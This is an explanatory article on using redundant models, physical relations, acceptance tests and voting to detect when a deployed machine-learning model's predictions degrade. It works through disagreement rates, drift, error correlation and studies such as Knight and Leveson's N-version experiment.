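# Redundant models and prediction checks: detecting when an AI model's performance degrades

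## What the pattern compares and which failures it is meant to catch

Machine-learning models learn from past data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Banks use them to flag fraudulent payments, hospitals to read scans, and subscription businesses to predict which customers will leave. A model's accuracy can fall after deployment, usually without an error message. This happens because the world changes or because something goes wrong with the model's input data.

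Engineers can detect degraded performance by running a second model on the same cases and comparing the outputs, or by waiting for the actual outcomes and scoring the predictions against them. Together, the two checks form a safety pattern, a reusable engineering design for a recurring problem. The primary model is the one whose output people or software act on. The checker is the second model, or sometimes a simple rule, whose output engineers compare with the primary model's.

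### Why a degraded model looks healthy

Conventional software monitoring tracks whether a service is running, how fast it responds and how often it returns an error. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) explain that these checks are not enough for a learned model, because the system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse. They call these silent failures. An ordinary yes/no classifier answers yes or no to any input in the right format, and it has no separate output for an input whose meaning has changed since training. Confidence scores are a weak defence because a model can be highly confident and wrong.

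*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a broken data pipeline at a music streaming service, where a model predicts which users will stop renewing. The model relies on activity counts, which the pipeline computes by matching users to their listening events. If the identifiers stop matching for some users, the pipeline fills their counts with zero. Low activity is normally a sign that a user will leave, so loyal listeners look like people about to cancel. Both the zero and the resulting score are valid values, so nothing crashes. When the researchers simulated this fault by zeroing the activity data for a random half of users, the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1) changed by about 0.09 on average.

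A second copy of a model will usually repeat such errors. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* explains why by contrasting software with the steel axle of a train. Whether one axle breaks is largely independent of whether another does, so an engineer can multiply probabilities to work out how much safety a spare adds. But software fails on the particular inputs that trigger a bug, and a second copy fails on the same inputs. Most trained models behave the same way, because after training they give the same answer to the same input every time. The chapter imagines an obstacle detector for trains that is right 99.99% of the time but consistently misses wheelchair users, whom a second copy of the detector would also miss.

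Redundancy therefore has to match the kind of fault. In *SafeDSE*, a method for choosing safety designs for embedded computers, Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki (2026) base the faults a checking program covers on where it runs. A checker on a different processor core can catch random hardware faults in the core that does the main work. A checker on the same core covers only systematic faults, the repeatable kind that come from an algorithm or a toolchain. Neither placement addresses a design fault that reappears in every implementation, which they note requires developing the software in genuinely different ways.

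### Model against model, prediction against outcome

In the first comparison, the primary model and the checker receive the same case, and a program records whether their outputs differ. The disagreement rate is the share of cases on which they differ. It can be computed as soon as both models have answered, without knowing the right answer, which makes it attractive for monitoring. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a family of methods that track disagreement statistics on unlabelled data from deployed models.

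Comparing two models' answers doesn't check either one against the correct answer. If a question has one right answer and the models disagree, at least one is wrong, but if they agree, both may be right or both may be wrong. A case that both models get wrong is a joint error. In a joint error on a yes/no question, the models always agree, because there is only one wrong answer.

The second comparison is between the prediction and the observed outcome, which is either what happened or a label that people trust. A yes/no prediction is either right or wrong. For a numerical prediction, the result is the residual, which is the observed value minus the predicted value. If a model forecasts 120 deliveries and 150 arrive, the residual is 30. This comparison does show whether the prediction was correct, but often only after a delay. Leest and colleagues point out that a bank may confirm fraud only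 after an investigation or a customer's complaint, and that a lender learns of a default months after granting the loan.

Physical systems can often reveal a bad prediction sooner. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a train whose speed is controlled by a learned model, with a separate safety controller that reads a gyro sensor and brakes if the train leans dangerously in a curve. The safety controller does not need to calculate the correct speed, because it can already measure the effect of a wrong one. How much an organisation must rely on the first comparison depends largely on how long it has to wait for the second.

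Writers on AI design often call the first comparison "cross-validation". *Multi-Model Decision-Maker*, a design pattern in the responsible AI catalogue of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, lists cross-validation among different models as a benefit of using several. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) applies the word to comparisons between identical redundant components. In both cases it means models checking one another while they are in service. In most machine-learning textbooks, it means the k-fold procedure, in which a developer splits labelled data into k parts, trains a model on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats until every part has served as the test. This estimates how well a model will generalise before anyone relies on it, but does not detect when the model later goes wrong.

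### Two ways for conditions to change

Drift is a change over time in the conditions under which a model works. Its two main forms call for different checks. If X is the input and Y is the right answer, P(X) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(Y|X) describes how likely each answer is to be right for a given input. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same, and concept drift as a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same.

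*Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) illustrates covariate shift with a business that makes predictions about its customers from social and economic facts. Over the years, the customer base changes. Suppose it comes to include more 25-year-old renters with a given income, who behave as such people always did. The correct prediction for each person is unchanged, but the model may still do worse because more of its predictions are now about kinds of people who were rare in its training data.

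In concept drift, the correct label for the same input changes over time. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy haze on chest X-rays, which doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

Two models with different designs may extrapolate differently on unfamiliar inputs, so covariate shift may raise their disagreement rate. Concept drift is harder to detect by comparing the models, because two models that learned the old relation between inputs and outcomes can keep agreeing while both are wrong. Comparing predictions with observed outcomes can reveal these errors once the outcomes arrive.

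Papers define "drift" differently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers, including covariate shift, while *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) calls covariate shift "data drift". Anyone auditing a monitoring tool should therefore find out which quantity its "drift" alarm measures. Recorded inputs can also change when the world has not. The failed match at the streaming service lowers recorded activity just as a real loss of interest would, but the remedy is to fix the pipeline, whereas a real change might call for retraining.

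### Detecting an error and outvoting it

Comparing two models can detect an error but can't correct it, because a disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong. Course notes from Florida State University describe the same limit for hardware modules. With three modules, if one disagrees with the other two, it is most likely at fault, and the system can continue with the majority's answer. Sailors had a similar rule for ships' clocks, which was to take either one chronometer or three, but never two.

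The gain from voting is easy to calculate if failures are independent. Let each of three modules be right with probability R. All three are right with probability R³, and exactly two are right with probability 3R²(1 − R), so the majority is right with probability

3R² − 2R³.

At R = 0.96 this comes to about 0.995, so the error rate falls from 4% to roughly 0.5%. Voting doesn't change reliability at R = 0.5, and it lowers reliability when R is below that. The formula doesn't hold if two modules tend to fail together, because two identical wrong answers outvote the right one.

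Despite the sailors' rule, a pair that can only detect a disagreement is useful wherever there is something safe to do after an alarm. *Tolerance of Design Faults* (Powell, Arlat and colleagues, 2011) describes the flight-control computers of the Airbus A320, each of which has two lanes running differently designed programs on the same inputs. Only the control lane drives the aircraft's moving surfaces. If the two lanes' results diverge, the computer's output is cut off and another self-checking computer takes over, so nobody has to work out in flight which lane was right.

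If no such replacement is available, a disagreement can go to a person. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with explicit rules, suggests having several models answer, using a rule to compare their answers, and treating a disagreement as "unclear" instead of forcing a yes or no.

### From triplicated circuits to design catalogues

The modern history of this pattern starts with John von Neumann's January 1952 lectures at the California Institute of Technology on building dependable machines from components that sometimes fail, published as von Neumann (1956), *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed two-out-of-three voting among three copies of a circuit. They simulated component failures on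 an IBM 704 and allowed for imperfect voting circuits. Identical copies made sense for this purpose because the failures of concern were parts wearing out or breaking at random.

Programs do not wear out, and three copies of one program share every bug, so in the 1970s computer scientists turned to running different versions of a program. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced in 1977, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, and the system takes a vote on the results. An alternative, the recovery block, runs one version, applies an acceptance test to its result and turns to the next version only if the test fails. Powell and colleagues trace the underlying idea of dissimilar computations to a nineteenth-century analysis of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers.

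N-version programming works as well as the formula predicts only if the versions fail on different inputs. In experiments since the 1980s, they have often failed on the same ones. Even so, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), voting among three AI-written programs cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131 in a million tests.

*Responsible-AI-by-Design* (2022) and *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) both apply the idea to learned models through a "multi-model decision-maker", in which different models perform the same task. The system may use the majority's answer or accept a result only when all the models agree, and a human operator can review the outputs and decide.

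The companion entry, CSIRO's *Homogeneous Redundancy*, is less convincing. To protect against a component whose behaviour is highly uncertain, it recommends running several identical AI components and accepting a result only when they agree. But identical copies of a deterministic model make the same mistakes, so their agreement helps catch hardware failures and offers little protection against a bad model. Most of the entry's own examples involve hardware, such as the two AI chips in each Tesla computer and Waymo's redundant brakes and steering.

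A catalogue entry describes a design but does not prove that it works. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

### A worked example

Suppose a system classifies 10,000 cases a day as yes or no. The primary model gets 4% of them wrong, or 400 a day, and the checker gets 6% wrong, or 600 a day. Assume for now that the errors are independent, so the checker is equally likely to fail on a case whether or not the primary model does. Then both fail on 0.04 × 0.06 = 0.24% of cases, or 24 a day. Only the primary model fails on 376, only the checker fails on 576, and both are right on the remaining 9,024.

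| Cases per day | Checker right | Checker wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Primary model right** | 9,024 | 576 | 9,600 |
| **Primary model wrong** | 376 | 24 | 400 |
| **Total** | 9,400 | 600 | 10,000 |

The models disagree on 376 + 576 = 952 cases, a disagreement rate of 9.52%. The comparison exposes 376 of the primary model's 400 errors, or 94%. That share equals the checker's accuracy because, under independence, the checker is as accurate on the cases the primary model gets wrong as it is on all cases.

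A disagreement exposes an error but doesn't show which model made it. In 576 of the 952 disagreements, about three in five, the primary model was right and the checker was wrong. A system that always switched to the checker's answer when the two disagreed would make 600 errors a day instead of the primary model's 400. Someone therefore has to review the disputed cases, about two and a half for each primary-model error found.

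The models agree on the other 9,048 cases, and only the 24 joint errors among them, about 0.27%, are wrong. Identifying those 24 requires observed outcomes, since further study of the two outputs can't distinguish them from the correct cases. The figure of 24 assumes that the models' errors are independent. If the two models tend to fail on the same cases, joint errors become more common and the 94% falls.

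## Choosing what the model is checked against

The checker in the worked example exposes 94% of the primary model's errors only because its own errors are independent of them. How close a real system comes to that depends on which checker engineers choose. They have five main options.

| Design | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Random hardware faults | Every error the model learned | Extra hardware and computing |
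| Same architecture, different random starts | Errors that depend on chance in training | Errors from shared data or design | Several training runs, and one run per model for each case |
| Different data, architecture or sensor | Errors peculiar to one model or sensor | Cases that are hard for all of them, and faults in whatever they still share | Separate development, data or equipment |
| Simpler or physics-based model | Outputs that break a known relation | Wrong outputs that fit the relation | Expert knowledge and tuning |
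| Acceptance test | Answers that fail a stated requirement | Wrong answers that meet it | Writing a good requirement |

### Copies and near-copies

A copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it repeats every error the model learned. A copy running on a second computer can still catch hardware faults, which usually affect one machine at a time. If radiation flips a bit in one computer's memory, that computer's output may change while the other's stays the same.

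In an early experiment on handwritten digits, Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, showed a trained network the same image 10,000 times and got the same result every time. They then skipped the test of two identical networks because they expected only random hardware errors to make the networks' results differ. Copies were useful on the Space Shuttle. deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, describe its four synchronised flight computers, which voted out any member that disagreed, and a fifth, independent computer that served as a backup.

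Training usually begins from random weights, so two training runs produce different networks even with the same data and architecture. An ensemble of such networks can catch errors caused by the randomness of a single run. It offers little protection against errors in the data, because every member learned from the same wrong labels. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), models with overlapping training data acquire shared biases, so they cannot be fully independent.

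Two of the networks Doran and Reif tested had the same architecture and differed only in numerical precision. Each was wrong on about 1.5% of the test images, and on 1.12% they gave the same wrong digit. Pairing either one with a network of a different architecture lowered that figure to between 0.17% and 0.25%, partly because the other networks were more accurate and there were fewer errors to share. A fairer measure is the share of the better network's errors that the other one repeated, which was 74% for these near-copies and 40–56% for the mixed pairs. Changing the architecture therefore helped but left about half of the errors undetected. It also doubled the disagreement rate, from 0.73% to about 1.5%.

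It would take fewer resources to get several confidence measures from one model and treat each as a separate check. In *Inherent Diverse Redundant Safety Mechanisms for AI-based Software Elements in Automotive Applications*, Pitale, Abbaspour and Upadhyay (2024) reject this for measures that use softmax, the function that turns a classifier's raw outputs into probabilities. A misleading softmax output can make all of these measures wrong.

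### Different data, architectures and sensors

Engineers who want more diversity can vary the model or its input. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared the two approaches in a driving simulator. They ran one object detector on five front cameras placed 30 cm apart, and five different detectors on the central camera's images. For each setup they measured coverage, roughly the share of objects that at least one version gets right.

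One detector with one camera had a coverage of 0.806. Adding a second camera raised this to 0.845, while adding a second model instead raised it to 0.904. Using all five cameras with one model gave 0.903, about the same as using two models with one camera. The comparison somewhat favours the second model, because the researchers scored the cameras on the objects visible from the centre. All five cameras also fed the same detector, so its learned errors remained whichever camera it used. A radar or lidar with its own software might add more coverage.

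The choice of partner also mattered. Pairs of detectors from the YOLO family, which have similar architectures, reached about 0.85. The best of the 21 pairs was FCOS with SSD, at 0.929, even though SSD had the lowest score of the five original detectors when tested alone. SSD was also in the worst pair, with an older YOLO model. A detector that is weak alone can therefore be a useful checker, but only testing it with the primary model will show whether it is.

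Coverage is an upper limit on the combined system's performance, because the system still has to pick the right version. With five cameras, coverage rose, but the combined system's mean average precision, a standard detection score, fell from 0.522 to 0.387 even under the most permissive voting rule. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a fatal case of poor combination. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had cameras, radar and lidar, and first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its classification then kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", so the software never correctly predicted her path.

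Bloomfield and Rushby also warn about checkers that share an input with the primary model. Several proposed safety checkers for self-driving cars test whether a planned manoeuvre is safe, but they rely on the same map of the surroundings as the planner. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, she won't be on the map, and neither program can account for her. To catch that error, the checker needs its own sensors or at least its own perception software.

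### Predicting what the output should be

The primary model can sometimes be checked against a known relation that predicts what its output should be, rather than against another learned model. Engineers call this analytical redundancy. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) distinguishes analytical redundancy, which compares measurements with a model's calculations, from physical redundancy, which compares parallel sensors.

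Suppose a learned model forecasts the water level in a tank with a floor area of 10 square metres. If 3 cubic metres flow in over the next hour and 1 flows out, the level must rise by 0.2 metres. This calculation requires no training data, and it shows that a forecast rise of 0.5 metres is 0.3 metres too high.

Real plants need many such relations. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026), a simulation study, uses twelve. One is a mass balance for the header (the pipe that collects the wells' output), and others link each well's flow to its pressure drop or temperature. Each relation takes its form from physics and its constants from data recorded during normal operation. The researchers set the alarm threshold on a separate stretch of normal data. They also run a learned model that predicts each sensor's reading from all the others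 and can pick up patterns not specified in the relations.

Writing the relations takes expert time, so *PIA* (2026) uses a language model to propose them from a description of the plant. For example, one relation might be that a pump's flow must be zero when the pump is off. A test tool shows how often the relations raise false alarms, which relations are responsible, and which signals no relation covers. Once the plant is running, ordinary software evaluates the relations without the language model, so the language model can't introduce new errors, although a badly written relation can still cause problems.

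The check raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold. *Chapter 4. FDI Approach*, a text on fault detection, points out that a residual below the threshold can mean either that the system is working or that it has a fault the check can't detect. An error of one centimetre in the tank forecast would probably disappear in the sensor noise. A broken flow meter is worse, because it corrupts the calculation meant to catch the error. Analytical redundancy saves weight and parts, which makes it attractive for small drones, but Wheeler, Seiler and colleagues note in *Performance Analysis of Fault Detection Systems* that it is harder to certify as safe than duplicate hardware.

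### Checking an answer without recomputing it

Acceptance tests rely on the fact that some answers are much easier to check than to produce. A school can check a timetable for double-booked rooms without knowing how to write one. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it doesn't matter how an AI system produced a plan, schedule or program code if a trusted verification tool accepts it. They give a similar example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the drone's position and override the AI, and the check doesn't depend on training data.

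An acceptance test's usefulness depends on the requirement it checks. *Tail-aware N-version Machine Learning Models for Reliable API Recommendation* (2026) describes models that recommend sequences of ready-made software functions to programmers. A filter drops any sequence containing a function that isn't on record. This catches invented function names, but it doesn't check whether a real function does what the programmer wanted. A stricter filter also drops sequences containing rarely used functions, so it will sometimes drop correct recommendations.

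*CVeDRL* (2026), a paper on generating tests for computer programs, gives a simple model of the trade-off. Let c be the probability that a test reaches the defect in a wrong program, and p the probability that the test then gives the correct verdict. If tests are independent, a wrong program passes all K tests with probability (1 − pc)^K, and a correct program does so with probability p^K. With c = 0.5, p = 0.9 and five tests, only 5% of wrong programs pass, but 41% of correct ones fail. Raising p to 0.99 reduces these rates to about 3% and 5%. Adding more tests at p = 0.9 would reject even more correct programs.

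Some outputs have no reliable test. Bloomfield and Rushby mention game strategies, and designs too unusual for the checking tool to analyse, such as an aeroplane whose left and right sides differ.

### When a vote helps

With three or more models, a system can vote. A majority of three independent models, each right with probability R, is right with probability

R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³.

At R = 0.9 this gives 2.43 − 1.458 = 0.972, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. At R = 0.4 it gives 0.48 − 0.128 = 0.352, which is worse than using one model. Subtracting R from the formula gives the gain from voting, R(1 − R)(2R − 1), which is negative whenever the members are usually wrong.

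This matters even for models with good average accuracy. Three models that are each right 90% of the time overall may be right only 40% of the time on some rare kind of case, where a majority vote is less accurate than a single model. The voting program can also fail. If it works with probability V, the vote is right with probability V(3R² − 2R³), so at R = 0.9 it beats a single model only if V is above about 0.926.

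Getting failures to be independent is the bigger problem. In the experiment on AI-written programs by Ron and colleagues, voting removed about two-thirds of the failures. But the formula predicts less than one failure in a million tests, and across all 17,296 possible trios of programs, voting left hundreds of times more than that. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes reporting this kind of shortfall as the fraction of the expected gain that voting delivers.

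### Majority, weighted and confidence-based voting

A majority vote counts every model equally, while a weighted vote gives better models more weight. Soft voting adds up the probabilities the models assign to each answer, so each model's confidence also affects the result. Suppose two models give "speed limit 80" a probability of 0.55 and "speed limit 30" 0.45, while a third gives "speed limit 30" 0.95. A majority vote chooses 80, but soft voting chooses 30, by 1.85 to 1.15. Soft voting is an improvement here only if the third model's confidence is justified.

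In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) compared these rules on a public set of German traffic signs. They trained three older image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, on the same images. They used half of 12,630 test images to set the weights and the other half to evaluate the results. They gave each confusion between two signs a severity score of 0, 1 or 10, depending on how dangerous it would be on the road. A model's weight was inversely proportional to its risk, which is its average severity score per image.

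| System | Accuracy | Serious errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 94.17% | 45 | 155 |
| VGG16 alone | 97.37% | 20 | 62 |
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Soft vote | 98.32% | 14 | 47 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |

The majority vote did worse than the best single model. If the models had failed independently at these error rates, about 0.3% of cases would have lacked a correct majority, but the system was wrong on 2.1%. The tie-breaking rule may have contributed, because the system used the answer from AlexNet, the weakest model, when all three disagreed.

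Weighted voting without probabilities has a different flaw here. EfficientNetB0 had a weight of 0.573, more than the other two models combined, so its prediction always won. The study reports 97.13% accuracy for this rule, which is probably a misprint, since it should match EfficientNetB0's 98.13%. The two results do match in a second random split of the test images. Anyone who uses weights should check that no model holds more than half of the total, because otherwise the other models' votes have no effect.

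The weighted soft vote was best on safety, but by a small margin. Its accuracy lead over EfficientNetB0 was about 17 images out of 6,315. In the second split it made 14 serious errors against EfficientNetB0's 16, a much smaller advantage than the earlier 11 against 17. The difference was larger under a strong attack that alters images slightly to cause errors. EfficientNetB0 alone then scored 55% with 118 serious errors, and the weighted soft vote scored 62% with 48. The majority vote also scored about 62% but made 338 serious errors. So the voting rule can greatly affect safety even when accuracy barely changes, although no rule prevented the system from failing when all its members were failing together.

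Setting weights and checking probabilities both require data, which is a reason to keep the simple majority vote. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) uses a majority vote of three different architectures because it needs no such data and can't overfit. If all three disagree, it picks the label with the highest average probability, which is a more sensible fallback than always trusting one model.

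The rule should also reflect how much harm each kind of error can do. deVadoss and Artzt imagine a car in which four of five modules identify an object as a plastic bag and one identifies it as a person. Under their consensus rule, the car drives on. If the lone module is right, someone may die, whereas a needless stop is usually less serious, so a designer could reasonably let one or two votes trigger the brakes. Whatever the rule, the system should record each module's answer, because monitoring relies on disagreement between modules, which the final result doesn't show.

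### Comparing outputs that are not labels

Class labels can be checked for an exact match, but numerical outputs almost never match exactly, so engineers set a tolerance. Suppose two forecasts have independent errors with standard deviations of 3 and 4 units. Their difference has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a tolerance of 15 units will produce about 27 false alarms in 10,000 comparisons.

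Engineers can also require the difference to persist before an alarm sounds, so that brief spikes don't trigger it, but this delays detection. *AI Space Cortex* (2025), which describes an experimental control system for space robots, sets both the tolerance and the persistence from the noise in normal test data. On a real mission, engineers would adjust both according to how many false alarms they could accept to miss fewer faults.

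Each object detector returns a list of boxes, so the system first has to work out which boxes refer to the same object. Nagao and Machida match two boxes if they have the same class and their overlap is at least half of the total area they cover. Two 10-by-10-pixel boxes, one shifted 3 pixels sideways, share 70 pixels out of 130, or 0.54, and count as a match. With a shift of 4 pixels, they share 60 out of 140, or 0.43, and the system treats them as two objects. After matching, the system can keep every object that any detector found, only those that at least half found, or only those that all found.

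It is also better to count objects than whole images. Suppose an image contains a person whom both detectors find, a bicycle that only one finds and a dog that both miss. Both detectors fail if the image is scored as a whole, but scoring by object shows that at least one was right on two of the three. Comparing the detectors would reveal the missed bicycle but not the missed dog.

Free text is the hardest output to compare, because two correct answcan have no words in common. The easiest solution is to reduce outputs to a common set of decisions, such as a label or a high-level command, and vote on those, as deVadoss and Artzt suggest. If the full text matters, a person or another language model has to judge whether the answers are equivalent, for instance by asking whether each one implies the other. "20 mg twice a day" and "40 mg a day in two equal doses" should count as a match, while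 "20 mg a day" should not. Engineers should test the judge on labelled pairs before trusting the disagreement rate, because it also makes mistakes. If it wrongly marks 2% of equivalent answers as different, it creates 180 false disagreements in every 9,000 cases where the models agree.

### A weaker checker and its false alarms

Engineers often have to choose between a checker that is accurate but similar to the primary model and one that is less accurate but different. In the system with 10,000 yes/no cases a day, the primary model makes 400 errors. A similar checker also makes 400 errors, half of them on cases the primary model gets wrong, so it exposes 200 errors and raises 200 false alarms. A cruder checker that is wrong on 12% of cases, independently of the primary model, exposes 352 errors but raises 1,152 false alarms, or about six extra false alarms for each extra error it exposes.

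Whether that is a good trade-off depends on what an alarm triggers. Six quick reviews may be worthwhile to catch a bad medical reading, but six emergency stops on a motorway would be dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby see this as the central difficulty for self-driving cars. Engineers can understand and thoroughly test a simple collision detector because it contains no learned parts, but its responses are crude. The primary model may correctly identify an object as an empty cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while the simple detector detects an unknown obstacle and brakes hard. To avoid such stops, the primary system may have to choose worse manoeuvres. A more sophisticated detector would raise fewer false alarms, but it would need machine learning to interpret its sensors, which would make it almost as hard to trust as the model it checks.

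Simple checkers also cover fewer situations than they seem to. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections.

They prefer to use both kinds of checker in layers, as nuclear power stations do. One system runs the plant, a second steps in early to keep it within safe limits, and a simple, thoroughly tested third shuts it down if the others fail. In a car, the second system could be a learned checker with its own perception software, which would change lanes before the emergency brake has to act. The simple checker still provides the guarantee, and the learned checker makes the simple one's false alarms rare enough to be acceptable.

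## Measuring whether the models fail on the same cases

Engineers can test whether two models fail independently before relying on one to check the other. They can run both models on a set of cases with known answers and calculate the error correlation, which describes how much more often the models fail on the same cases than they would if their failures were independent.

### The independence test

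1. Draw a random sample of the cases the system handles and label all of them. Labelling only the disagreements won't work, because joint errors on yes/no questions occur only where the models agree.
2. Run both models on every case and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Among the n cases, count the primary model's errors (A), the checker's errors (B) and the joint errors (J).
4. Calculate how many joint errors independence would produce, which is AB/n.
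5. Compare J with that number by calculating

φ = (nJ − AB) / √(AB(n − A)(n − B)).

φ (phi) is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to right-or-wrong data. It is 0 if J equals AB/n, positive if there are more joint errors than that, and negative if there are fewer. If either model made no errors in the sample, φ is undefined.

Suppose the test gives φ = 0.3 for the system with 10,000 cases a day, where the primary model is wrong on 4% of cases and the checker on 6%. Rearranging the formula gives a joint error rate of

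0.04 × 0.06 + 0.3 × √(0.04 × 0.96 × 0.06 × 0.94) ≈ 0.0024 + 0.0140 = 0.0164,

or about 164 cases a day instead of 24.

| Cases per day (rounded) | φ = 0 | φ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 24 | 164 |
| Only primary model wrong | 376 | 236 |
| Only checker wrong | 576 | 436 |
| Both models right | 9,024 | 9,164 |
| Disagreements | 952 | 673 |
| Primary model's errors exposed | 94% | 59% |
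| Agreed answers that are wrong | 0.27% | 1.75% |

When the models fail on the same cases more often, the check raises fewer alarms even though it has become worse. Each model makes as many errors as before, but disagreements fall by 29%, so anyone who watches only the disagreement rate might conclude that the models have improved. An answer that both models agree on is now more than six times as likely to be wrong.

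φ can't reach 1 in this example because the models have different error rates. If the checker repeated all 400 of the primary model's errors, φ would be only 0.81, yet the comparison would expose nothing. An auditor should therefore report the share of the primary model's errors exposed, 1 − J/A, as well as φ.

### How much labelled data the test needs

A small excess of joint errors could be due to chance. To check, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* divides the excess, J − AB/n, by the standard deviation it would have if the models failed independently. The result simplifies to z = φ√(n − 1), and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance unless the sample is very small.

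With 1,000 labelled cases, the primary model in the running example should make about 40 errors. The expected number of joint errors is 2.4 if the models fail independently and about 16 if φ = 0.3. The latter gives z ≈ 9.5, which is more than enough to reject independence, but 40 errors allow only a rough estimate of the share that the checker exposes. If it exposes 24 of them, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 75%. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many labelled cases.

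Wrong labels are a less obvious problem, because the test counts a joint error whenever both models are right and the label is wrong. Suppose the models are independent, but 1% of the labels in the running example are wrong. About 90 of the 9,024 cases that both models got right would look like joint errors, and φ would be about 0.15 instead of 0. An auditor should recheck the labels of apparent joint errors before attributing those errors to the models.

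### Why working separately is not enough

It seems natural that two programs will fail independently if two teams write them without talking to each other. In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed mathematically why this doesn't follow. Imagine all the programs that separate teams might write for a task, and let θ be the share of them that fail on a particular case. A hard case has a high θ. Two separately written programs both fail on that case with probability θ², so their joint error rate over all cases is

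mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the joint error rate if the models failed independently. The variance can't be negative, so the actual joint error rate is always at least that high, and it is higher whenever some cases are harder than others.

Suppose two teams each write a program that fails on 31% of hard cases, which make up a tenth of the total, and on 1% of the rest. Each program's error rate is 0.1 × 0.31 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 4%. If their errors were independent across all cases, we would expect both programs to fail on 16 of 10,000 cases. Instead, we would expect both to fail on about 97, of which 96 are hard cases and one is easy. This is a correlation of φ ≈ 0.21, even though neither team influenced the other.

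Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller answered in 1989 that the teams need not use the same method. If methods 1 and 2 have difficulties θ₁ and θ₂, the joint error rate is

mean of θ₁ × mean of θ₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the two methods have the same failure rates as before but struggle with different tenths of the cases, both fail on about 7 cases in 10,000, fewer than the 16 expected if their failures were independent. Such pairs are hard to find. Fog is much harder for a camera than for a radar, but two vision models trained on different photographs will probably both struggle with it.

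### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. In the experiment, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification and agreed not to discuss it with one another. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile.

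Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. Each got a different set, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million further tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million tests. They counted a program as failing a test if any of its 241 results was wrong.

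Six of the programs never failed, and the other 21 were right on more than 99% of the tests. (Some later accounts give different numbers. Ron and colleagues, for instance, say 24 programs failed.) But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. The z-score was 100.5, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

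Their table of joint failures also shows a limitation of φ, which is the same whichever program checks the other, even though the share of errors exposed can differ. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed on all of those and 613 others. φ for this pair is about 0.59. If the Irvine program checked the Virginia program, it would expose errors only where the two gave different wrong answers. If the Virginia program checked the Irvine program, it would expose at least 613 of the Irvine program's 936 errors, or 65%.

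Joint errors have to be counted directly, because finding the same mistake in the code of two programs doesn't show how often they fail together. About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on only eight tests. Another shared fault involved checking whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees. Some students checked for only one of these angles. This made one program fail on 231 tests and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

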